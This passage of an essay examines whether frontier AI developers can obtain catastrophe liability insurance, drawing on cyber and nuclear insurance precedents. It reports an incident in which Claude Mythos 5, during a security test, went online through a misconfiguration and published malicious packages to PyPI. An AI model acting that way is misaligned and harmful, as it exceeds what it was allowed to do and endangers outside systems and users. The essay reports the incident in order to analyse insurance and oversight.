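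Kyle Logue, another insurance scholar, offers a partial reply in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026). He supports no-fault liability for physical injuries from products such as self-driving cars and medical AI. He argues that health and disability insurers do not adjust their premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid the dangerous ones. The duplicate cover therefore provides an incentive that health insurance does not. But Logue's case also requires that the remaining risk be insurable and idiosyncratic, meaning that accidents happen separately. Catastrophes do not meet that condition, so his argument gives little support to a catastrophe mandate.

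The proposers have better replies to Geistfeld's argument, which is strongest when the people who might be hurt are also the customers who pay the higher price. Weil is largely concerned with people outside the transaction, such as residents of a town that loses power after an AI-assisted attack, who may never have paid the developer anything. Trout's policy would also cover losses that ordinary policies almost always exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, so less of its cover would duplicate existing insurance. Some still would, since an engineered epidemic would fill hospitals with patients whose health insurers would have paid for their care anyway.

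The calculation also changes for rare disasters, where a small reduction in risk can justify the premium. The developer in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or $1 billion a year on average. A $300 million policy at Trout's top rate costs $30 million. Even if all of that were wasted on duplicate cover, the policy would be worth having if the insurer's inspections cut the risk by more than 3%. A skeptic can reply that the insurer may not reduce the risk at all, or that the risk is far below 0.1%. At one chance in a million, the expected harm is only $1 million a year, so even inspections that eliminated the risk would not justify the premium.

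In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies already cover AI harms without mentioning them, and they expect policies that name AI explicitly to grow as cyber insurance did, into a US business of $16.6 billion. They may well be right about everyday harms, but this gives little reason to expect a $2 billion policy for catastrophes to be available, because insurers can sell many small policies and still refuse to write a single large one.

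## The cover OpenAI and Anthropic have, and what insurers will sell

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with help from the insurance broker Aon. According to Dey (2025), who summarized the story for Reuters but could not verify it, one of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against it.

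The higher figure, $300 million, fits Trout's estimate that specialist insurers might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover. But Trout also expects insurers to exclude biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. If OpenAI's policy has those exclusions, it would pay nothing to the victims of such disasters.

OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had discussed putting it in a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. By then OpenAI had raised $60 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), or 200 times the reported cover. Such a fund would not increase OpenAI's assets or give any outsider a reason to inspect the company. It could still help victims a little, because money held in a captive is harder to spend on chips and salaries.

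### Anthropic's settlement and its warning to investors

Anthropic has already faced a bill nearly as large as the policy Trout proposes. In September 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it over copyright. Insurance covered part of the settlement at most. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Anthropic paid the settlement from its balance sheet. The *Financial Times* reported only that Anthropic was using some of its own funds, and EconoFact calls the exact share unclear. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus, a year later, showed that insurance had not covered the full amount.

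Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus, on October 26 ahead of a planned public share sale. The prospectus warns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) picks out from the more usual warnings. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) gives the fullest account of the passage on insurers, reporting Anthropic's warning that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise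 to cover the harm from a severe incident.

The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding the risk, and "may lack" is neither an estimate nor a report that insurers refused to sell. The warning is also about the worst cases, so it is no evidence that Anthropic could not buy a $2 billion policy. The cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called the warning a signal in an interview (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*), but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and treats most problems of controlling AI as routine (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

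Sellers also lists two disclosures about smaller losses. Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when people sue a company's managers, is getting more expensive. The company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses with no upper limit. If a faulty model cost 5,000 business customers $1 million each, a developer that had given them all uncapped indemnities would owe $5 billion. A cap of $100,000 per customer would reduce that to $500 million. The developer's insurer might pay none of it, because liability policies often exclude debts that a company owes only because of a contract.

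### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most of the recent news about insurers retreating from AI concerns businesses that use models, not the companies that train them. If an accounting firm's AI agent files incorrect tax returns and clients sue, the firm will turn to its professional liability policy. If that policy never mentions AI, the insurer will probably have to pay, even though it never priced the risk. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that silent cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The study comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which sells the specialist cover that would replace silent cover.

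Insurers have begun to remove silent cover. In July 2025 Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets such as data and software, described some early exclusions to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He cited professional liability policies that exclude decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms, and cyber policies that may exclude the use of training data without explicit consent. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued a form that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury.

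More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. In April *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The figure is a share of requests, not policies, and insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion when a customer renews. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

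An exclusion in the accounting firm's policy does not reduce a developer's own cover. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out a region and its residents sued OpenAI, OpenAI would claim on its own policy. Such exclusions could still help or hurt developers indirectly. A business that loses its cover has more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer, or to sue it after a loss. But an insurer that has removed silent AI risk from thousands of business policies has a much clearer idea of how much it could lose in a single AI disaster, and might then be more willing to insure a developer up to a fixed sum.

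OpenAI and Anthropic have kept training and selling models while facing claims much larger than their insurance would pay. They are exceptions to CSIS's argument that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Lack of insurance stops a company only when someone else requires coverage. In CSIS's main example, sanctions in 2012 cut Iranian oil tankers off from liability insurance, and exports plummeted because nearly all major oil terminals turn away uninsured ships. No one currently blocks frontier developers that lack insurance, but a mandate would give someone that role.

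### What specialist insurers sell

There is a small market for policies that explicitly cover AI. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI wording to seven of its product lines. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Before offering cover, underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI. Trout lists several start-ups in the same business, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer.

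These insurers have not settled on one product. Some guarantee that a model will perform as promised. Others try to break the customer's system with hostile inputs, review its management or estimate losses from past lawsuits, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The intended customers are businesses that use AI in fields such as health care, finance and hiring. A typical claim might involve an AI agent that mistakenly approves $50,000 in payments, or a hiring tool that screens out a protected group.

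CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Kalinich told the senators in 2025 that the limits on such policies were too small for larger clients. A large company can get more cover by buying layers from many insurers, an arrangement known as a tower. The first insurer might pay the first $50 million of a loss, the second the next $50 million, and so on. OpenAI's reported $300 million would take six such layers. Trout's $2 billion would take 40, and there are far fewer than 40 specialist AI insurers, so he would also need general insurers to take part, including some of those now writing exclusions.

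The low limits may be temporary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include Kalinich and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Cover for businesses that use agents would not automatically extend to a developer's catastrophic liability, but it would give insurers experience with the same models.

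### The summer's security incidents and the call for checks

An incident involving one of Anthropic's models has already raised a hard question about policy wording. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told that its environment had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. It opened a disposable email account and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes that security companies ran all of them as isolated test systems, so the damage was probably small.

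Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, connects the incident with a question Erin Kenneally raised a year earlier in the same trade publication. She asked whether a technology company's network security policy would pay if customers sued because its AI agents had broken into systems, destroyed data or spread malicious code. Insurers wrote many of these policies for companies that are attacked, so the wording may not cover a company whose own software attacks others. An insurer might also argue that the agent acted deliberately and that the policy covers only accidents. A mandate would have to settle these points in advance and cover testing, because this incident happened during testing.

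In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a promise to let evaluators work inside the company, with the rest of its plan for pacing frontier development depending on action across the industry. Mandatory checks would not require developers to buy insurance, but they could make it easier to sell, because an insurer that could read the evaluators' reports would have less to find out for itself. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most basic obstacle to covering AI, ahead of the possible size of the losses.

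### How one model can produce thousands of claims

An AI agent that mistakenly approves $50,000 of payments at one company causes a small loss for an insurer. But if the fault lies in a model that 20,000 companies use, the same mistake across all of them would cost $1 billion. An insurer covering 1,000 of those companies would owe $50 million, even though each claim would be far below its policy limit. Policy limits cap only what an insurer pays each customer, so 1,000 policies with limits of $25 million each could in principle cost it $25 billion.

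Kalinich thinks insurers are least able to afford this kind of loss. He told the senators that correlated AI losses are hard to price and to reinsure. He also told the *Financial Times* that insurers broadly lacked enough capacity for the companies that supply the models. Aon repeated the general warning in November 2026, expressing concern about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

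Choosing customers that use different AI models may spread an insurer's risk less than it seems to. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by Zurich, an insurer, and the University of St. Gallen, which found that AI losses can spread even where the providers differ. Plausible reasons are that competing models learn from much of the same text, run in the same few companies' data centers, and are often fooled by the same tricks.

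If 20,000 businesses each lose $50,000 and sue the developer, or claim under its indemnities, that one company faces a $1 billion liability. The developer's insurer and the businesses' insurers may then be paying for the same event, and they probably share reinsurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion of direct losses. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but the arithmetic is not absurd, since 20,000 businesses losing $5 million each would produce that total.

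### Why $735 billion of reinsurance does not go far

Reinsurers worldwide had $735 billion of capital in mid-2025, up from $575 billion at the end of 2022, according to Aon's *Snapshot Guide to the Reinsurance Renewal*. A $2 billion policy would equal less than 0.3% of that capital. Reinsurers also made money in the first half of 2025, when claims and expenses took about 95 cents of each dollar of premium despite the California wildfires.

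But the $735 billion already backs promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes, plane crashes and much else. It also belongs to many separate companies. A reinsurer that lost a large part of its capital on a single policy might lose its credit rating, and with it much of its other business. So each company limits how much it will risk losing on any one risk, and sets a lower limit when it does not trust the price. The table uses invented percentages to show how these limits affect the total.

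| Capital each reinsurer will risk on one developer | If all reinsurers take part | If reinsurers with a quarter of the capital take part |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 0.5% | $3.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.7 billion | $0.2 billion |

The bottom row is close to the coverage developers can reportedly buy. Raising that to $2 billion would require more reinsurers to take part or the same ones to risk more, and either depends on how much they trust the price.

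Correlated losses reduce the amount further. A reinsurer that puts $50 million behind a developer may also stand behind hundreds of business policies with silent AI cover, and may own shares in technology companies that would fall in value after a disaster. It has to count all of these against the same maximum. Also, about $121 billion of the total is what Aon calls alternative capital. Investors from outside the industry provide it, often for specific dangers such as hurricanes, and they would have to agree separately to take on AI.

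Insurers face the same limits with risks they understand well. S&P Global expects them to have trouble fully insuring the largest data centers, where the buildings and equipment at one site can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Fire, flood and storm damage to a data center is still easier to insure than an AI developer's liability, which has no long loss record, no physical site to inspect, and no property value to cap the loss.

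### A $300 million, a $2 billion and a $1 trillion loss

The next table compares the available money with three possible losses, on the generous assumption that each source pays in full and no exclusion applies.

| Source of money | Share of a $300 million loss | Share of a $2 billion loss | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist policy of $50 million | 17% | 2.5% | 0.005% |
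| OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million | 100% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's $131 billion of cash | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| All $735 billion of reinsurance capital | 100% | 100% | 74% |

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash. Anthropic reported a loss of about $81 billion for the first half of 2026, but he attributes it to an accounting effect of its rising share price and puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion. In mid-2025, Trout worried that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt Anthropic, but the company could now pay that from cash. On these figures, the judgment-proof argument applies to Anthropic only for losses above roughly $100 billion, which no insurer will cover.

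Victims might still have access to much less than $131 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If a disaster destroyed its business, the suppliers would claim compensation for the broken contracts. They could resell some of the computing power, so their claims might total, say, $200 billion. If victims were owed $50 billion, and the two groups shared the cash in proportion to their claims, victims would receive about $26 billion. A liability insurer's payment normally goes to the victims alone, so a $2 billion policy would be worth more to them than $2 billion of the developer's cash.

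## Cyber insurance: pricing a new and changing risk

Reinsurers will risk more money on a developer if they trust the premium, and cyber insurance is the nearest precedent for setting that premium. When insurers began selling cyber insurance in the late 1990s, they had almost no record of losses, the technology changed constantly, and one failure could hit thousands of customers at once.

### How generative AI scores on Berliner's criteria

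Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. They marked each criterion green, yellow or red, with red meaning that the risk violates that criterion under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | What an insurer looks for | Generative AI in business use |
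|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a recognizable pattern | Hard to judge where nobody has validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive it | Bad code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Moderate | Potentially high, for example from regulatory fines |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Little data yet, but enough losses likely in the medium term |
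| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers may struggle to check how firms manage the risk |
| Adequate premiums | They cover costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Harmful or biased content may be a problem |
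| Legality | The law is clear enough to write a policy | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

In summarizing the result, CSIS says in one place that generative AI fails three criteria and strains five more, and in another that it fails three and strains the other six. It also counts loss frequency as a failure, whereas Jia and colleagues' own summary singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They call the ratings subjective, so the exact count matters less than which criteria are marked red. All of those are among the first five, which concern whether an insurer can estimate and absorb the losses.

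These ratings are for businesses that use generative AI. A frontier developer's catastrophic liability would rate worse on frequency. Chatbots will give bad advice often enough for insurers to estimate the resulting losses, but events such as AI-assisted blackouts should be too rare to provide enough data.

### How cyber insurers started without data

The first cyber policies covered little more than online content or software, and their limits were very low, according to the same Geneva Association (2025) report. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen, and many of those people sued. By 2015 the average breached firm was spending $1.07 million on legal costs, according to a survey cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers concentrated on data breaches at first because the notification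 laws gave them at least some figures to work from. Later they added other threats, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

US cyber insurance premiums came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, and domestic insurers reported 56,323 claims, more than six times as many as in 2017. These figures are from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, as reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Worldwide premiums passed $16 billion, according to *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (Risk & Insurance, 2026), so the $16.6 billion that Abraham and Sharkey give for the United States alone is probably a worldwide total.

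Analysts use the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums earned, to judge whether insurers charged the right price. An insurer that earns $100 million in premiums and pays $53 million in claims has a loss ratio of 53%. The other $47 million has to cover salaries, commissions and a return on capital. Trout puts the usual target at 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% means that either premiums were too low or claims were unexpectedly high. An insurer with a ratio below 40% may be charging so much that it loses customers.

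Trout thinks that, by this measure, insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world. WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. The cyber loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide. Insurers lost between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large increase in premiums. Even among specialists that write the biggest and most complex policies, few paid out more than they earned between 2015 and 2017, and most that did recovered within a year or two.

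Cyber insurers' record looks less impressive when losses outside cyber policies are counted. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion for the NotPetya cyberattack from its property insurers, and cyber loss ratios leave such claims out. Cyber policies also exclude or cap many catastrophic losses, as Trout acknowledges. Insurance pays for only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to a study that Hinton mentions. Insurers have learned to make money on the part of the risk they choose to keep, but Trout's mandate would forbid several of the exclusions that helped them do so.

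Cyber insurers have also not yet had their worst year. Trout collects several estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost, including these:

| Year of estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | $1.02 trillion |
| 2018 | Losses in the world's financial sector, once in 100 years | $270 billion to $350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured US losses, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
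| 2023 | US economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | $1.1 trillion |
| 2023 | Insured US losses, once in 250 years | $30 billion |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differing definitions. Trout thinks the estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if they used the same definition, but an insurer would still not know whether to charge $1 million or $10 million for the same catastrophe cover.

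The $30 billion loss would be more than three times all US cyber premiums in 2025. A once-in-250-years event has about a 90% chance of not happening in a market's first 25 years. Good loss ratios so far were therefore likely whether insurers had charged enough for such an event or nothing for it.

### The ransomware years and the price cuts since

Insurers' clearest mistake was over ransomware. Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, when companies sent staff home before their IT departments were ready and criminals exploited people's fear and their dependence on official advice. He notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the jump to 2019, before any lockdown, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Ransomware wasn't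 new either, since WannaCry was an earlier example.

Cyber insurers soon learned from a surge in claims that they were charging too little. They corrected their prices quickly because cyber policies usually last a year, which lets an insurer reprice all its customers within twelve months. An AI developer's insurer might get no such warning before a single claim used up the whole policy.

Prices have since fallen. In the first quarter of 2026, US cyber insurers cut their rates for the eighth quarter in a row, even though the loss ratio had risen from 48.7% to 53% in 2025. That was the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An analyst at the rating agency AM Best, quoted by Reinsurance News, said the surge had raised prices immediately, whereas this time the price cuts were accelerating.

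The regulators think prices have not caught up with the threats. They cite an estimate that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reports that warnings about AI-assisted attacks from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had not affected premiums either. The rating agency Moody's sees cyber exposure gradually entering property and casualty policies that insurers never priced for it (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

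This evidence does not prove that insurers are being reckless. The average loss ratio of 53% is well within Trout's target range, and competition may simply be bringing down the high prices insurers charged after the surge. Ratios vary widely between insurers, though. In 2025 Beazley's was 16% and Berkshire Hathaway's was 88%, and a few large claims may explain part of that gap. More importantly for a mandate, plentiful capital can push premiums down while the danger grows, and a developer whose premium fell for that reason would learn nothing about its own safety.

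### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff's central argument is that insurers can set an average price that keeps them solvent and still know little about which customers are riskier. They recall that in October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would use their claims data to find out which protections worked and give discounts to firms that adopted them.

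According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this largely failed to happen. Insurers rely on long questionnaires that ask, for example, whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. If two hospitals of the same size both answer yes, but one has left it switched off on some old accounts, the insurer can't see the difference from their answers. Most insurers base the premium on revenue and industry anyway, so the careful hospital pays as much as the careless one and has no financial reason to stay careful.

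Insurers also do not always learn from their claims. When lawyers keep damaging information out of later lawsuits, they sometimes keep it out of the insurers' records too, so an insurer can pay hundreds of claims without finding out which precautions would have prevented them.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI risks to be harder still. Companies need not report many AI incidents, and a victim's insurer may never discover that an attacker used a model to write malicious code. They make an exception for harms that are frequent and visible, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For other harms, they want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests early on. The government did not pass a general law requiring critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the meeting.

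### Trout's reply, and whether it works for six developers

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) concedes that insurers may fail to price individual AI systems accurately. He defends crude premiums using economists' distinction between the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives, and the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. A premium based on scale does not reward care, but it does make expansion more expensive.

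Insurers can also require precautions even when they cannot price them. Trout says cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual questionnaire. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacks protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

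The argument that premiums curb activity is weak for the richest developers, because the premiums are small relative to their cash. Suppose a developer pays $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, and the insurer charges in proportion to the number of users. Doubling its users would cost the developer another $30 million a year. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash is more than 4,000 times that amount. Even a $2 billion policy at the same rate would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.15% of the cash. Such premiums could slow a startup but would hardly affect a release by Anthropic or Google.

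Scale is also a less reliable guide to danger for frontier AI developers than for cyber insurance customers. Cyber insurers can compare their customers' revenue with tens of thousands of claims a year, but nobody can do this with half a dozen developers and no catastrophes. Some of the danger has little to do with the number of customers. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a test, and would have done the same if Anthropic had had no customers. The computation used in training might be a better basis for the premium, but no insurer knows whether doubling it raises the chance of a disaster by 10% or multiplies it by ten.

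The models also change quickly. A developer may release several within one policy year, so an assessment made at the start could describe a product that is no longer for sale. Trout proposes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. As he says, this is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant, and an insurer could repeat it for every release. However, it provides only part of the information needed to set a price. A thousand attempts to get help with a biological weapon can show how often the safeguards fail, but not how many people will seriously seek that help or how many of them could complete a weapon.

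Trout's point about required precautions holds up better. Some precautions go out of date slowly, such as securing a model against theft or checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet. An insurer could insist on these without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. For precautions that go out of date faster, it could require new tests before each release instead of a fixed list of safeguards. It could also send its own inspectors, as nuclear insurers do. Bargaining power remains a problem, because competing insurers may keep their demands light, as many cyber insurers do for fear of upsetting clients.

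Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks insurers can price, although it expects past data to be a weak guide to the most important ones. Cyber insurance supports the case for disclosure, since laws requiring companies to report breaches gave insurers their first usable data. US insurers must now report their cyber premiums and claim counts to regulators, as NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) describes. A similar system for AI would first help insurers price ordinary claims. For catastrophes, the useful reports would be about near misses, which produce no claims and so never appear in loss ratios.

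### Risks that insurers can't measure and risks they haven't thought of

Trout draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of insurance. He argues that insurers competently handle risks they recognize but cannot measure well (known unknowns), but fail badly with risks they have not thought of (unknown unknowns).

His best example is COVID-19. Life insurers knew that a pandemic could kill many policyholders at once. They had modeled this risk from past epidemics, European rules made them hold capital against it, and they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income fared worse, because they had not foreseen that governments would close shops and offices for months. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, then lost in court because the wording was unclear.

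The two kinds of insurer faced the same virus, and everyone in the industry knew that pandemics happen. The second group failed to foresee how a virus could lead to insurance claims. Similarly, an insurer that knows an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon may still have to work out who would sue, for what, and under which clause. Trout suggests regular exercises in which insurers work through disaster scenarios. These would probably help, since the list of named catastrophes in his mandate would leave out any that its drafters had not imagined.

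There are two reasons to doubt that insurers would price even the named catastrophes well. First, life insurers had past epidemics to work from, while an AI insurer would have scenarios and expert opinion. Second, ransomware was a known risk by 2019, yet insurers underpriced it. If ransomware counts as an unforeseen risk because the pandemic made it worse, almost any pricing failure could be called unforeseen afterwards, and the claim that insurers price known risks well could never be disproved.

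### What a premium of 6% to 10% implies

At the rates insurers suggested to Trout, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Suppose the policy either pays in full or pays nothing. The table compares the premium with the expected loss at three probabilities of a payout. The last column covers six developers holding such policies for ten years, assuming their losses are independent.

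| Yearly chance of a full loss | Expected loss per year | Premium as a multiple of expected loss | Chance of no claims from six developers in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 million | 60 to 100 | 94% |
| 1% | $3 million | 6 to 10 | 55% |
| 5% | $15 million | 1.2 to 2 | 5% |

Before expenses, the premium would cover the expected loss if the yearly chance was at most 6% to 10%. An insurer aiming for a loss ratio of 50% would charge this much if it put the chance at 3% to 5%. If it put the chance at 1%, it would expect a loss ratio of 10% to 17%, far below the level at which Trout suspects overpricing. At typical cyber rates, the same limit would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million.

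An insurer can set a price, and a high one protects it against a wide range of errors in its risk estimate. The developer may be paying a fair rate or 100 times the expected loss, and it would take many years of claims data to find out which. Ten years without a claim would make a 5% chance look very unlikely, but would be consistent with either 1% or 0.1%. By then the developers would have replaced their models many times. An insurer would have to rely on expert judgment, as terrorism insurers do.

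## Nuclear power: compulsory cover before any accident record

Nuclear insurers also had to start from expert judgment. In 1957 the United States made liability cover compulsory for large power reactors, before its first commercial plant had opened and insurers had any claims to study. Trout based his first proposal for AI on this law. Insurers sold the required cover, but they would pay only a small part of the cost of a severe accident.

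### The bargain of 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but power companies and equipment makers held back. A major accident seemed unlikely, but the claims could far exceed any insurance they could buy. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that insurers had never before offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover.

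The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-256* (1957), better known as the Price-Anderson Act, required operators of reactors with at least 100,000 kilowatts of electrical capacity to carry liability cover equal to the "maximum amount available from private sources", which was $60 million. The government would pay up to $500 million more per accident, in return for a yearly fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat output. The operator of a reactor producing 600,000 kilowatts of heat would have paid $18,000 a year, or about 0.004% of the government's commitment. The law capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the private and government cover.

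Congress required only as much cover as insurers were willing to sell, so the mandate did not become a ban. Trout's later minimum of $2 billion is a fixed sum, deliberately set above what the market offers. The nuclear industry also wanted the law. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability, so compulsory insurance was a small burden by comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic already train frontier models with little cover, so lawmakers have less to offer them in return for accepting a mandate.

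### How insurers pooled their capital

Insurers raised the $60 million through pools. The successor to those pools is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a voluntary joint underwriting association. Each member promises to pay a fixed share of any loss and receives the same share of the premium, after expenses. A member with 5% of a $500 million policy would owe at most $25 million and would not have to cover the share of a member that went bankrupt.

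Members also know that they will not face claims from the same accident under their other policies. All ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), so an insurer would not have to pay claims on the thousands of homes it covers near a plant. The operator's policy also covers anyone else who helped cause the accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. Insurers have only begun to separate AI risk in this way, by writing exclusions into business policies.

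Even with these protections, members commit little of their capital. In 2019 the pool had 23 members with a combined surplus of more than $300 billion. They kept 66% of each $450 million policy, or $297 million, which is about 0.1% of that surplus. They passed 27% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by power companies, and the rest to reinsurers abroad. If the world's reinsurers were as cautious about an AI developer, they could not supply Trout's $2 billion.

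The limit on a site policy has risen from $60 million to $500 million, but inflation accounts for the whole increase. In 2019 dollars, the original limit was worth $546 million, more than the $450 million available that year. The limit rose in 2003, 2010 and 2017, even though several insurers left the pool after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one left after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Six decades of experience made insurers willing to keep selling cover, but not to sell more of it in real terms. Part of the reason may be that the law never required them to provide more than they chose to offer.

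### Who pays for a $10 billion accident

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's indemnity with a commitment from reactor operators to pay. Each operator now owes a retrospective premium for every large reactor it runs, due only after an accident, wherever the accident happens. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, insurance and retrospective premiums together exceeded $560 million, and the government's indemnity for large reactors effectively ended.

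A site's $500 million policy pays first. Operators then owe up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, which brings the total to $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the payment to $165.9 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress has committed to consider further relief if that money runs out, but has not promised any amount.

The table applies these layers to accidents costing $10 billion and $56.8 billion. The larger figure is the highest estimate that Arceneaux and colleagues collected from the operators' own risk studies. Each estimate is for the most expensive accident considered at a plant, and the lowest was $6 billion.

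| Source of money | Maximum | $10 billion accident | $56.8 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI policy for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $15.0 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
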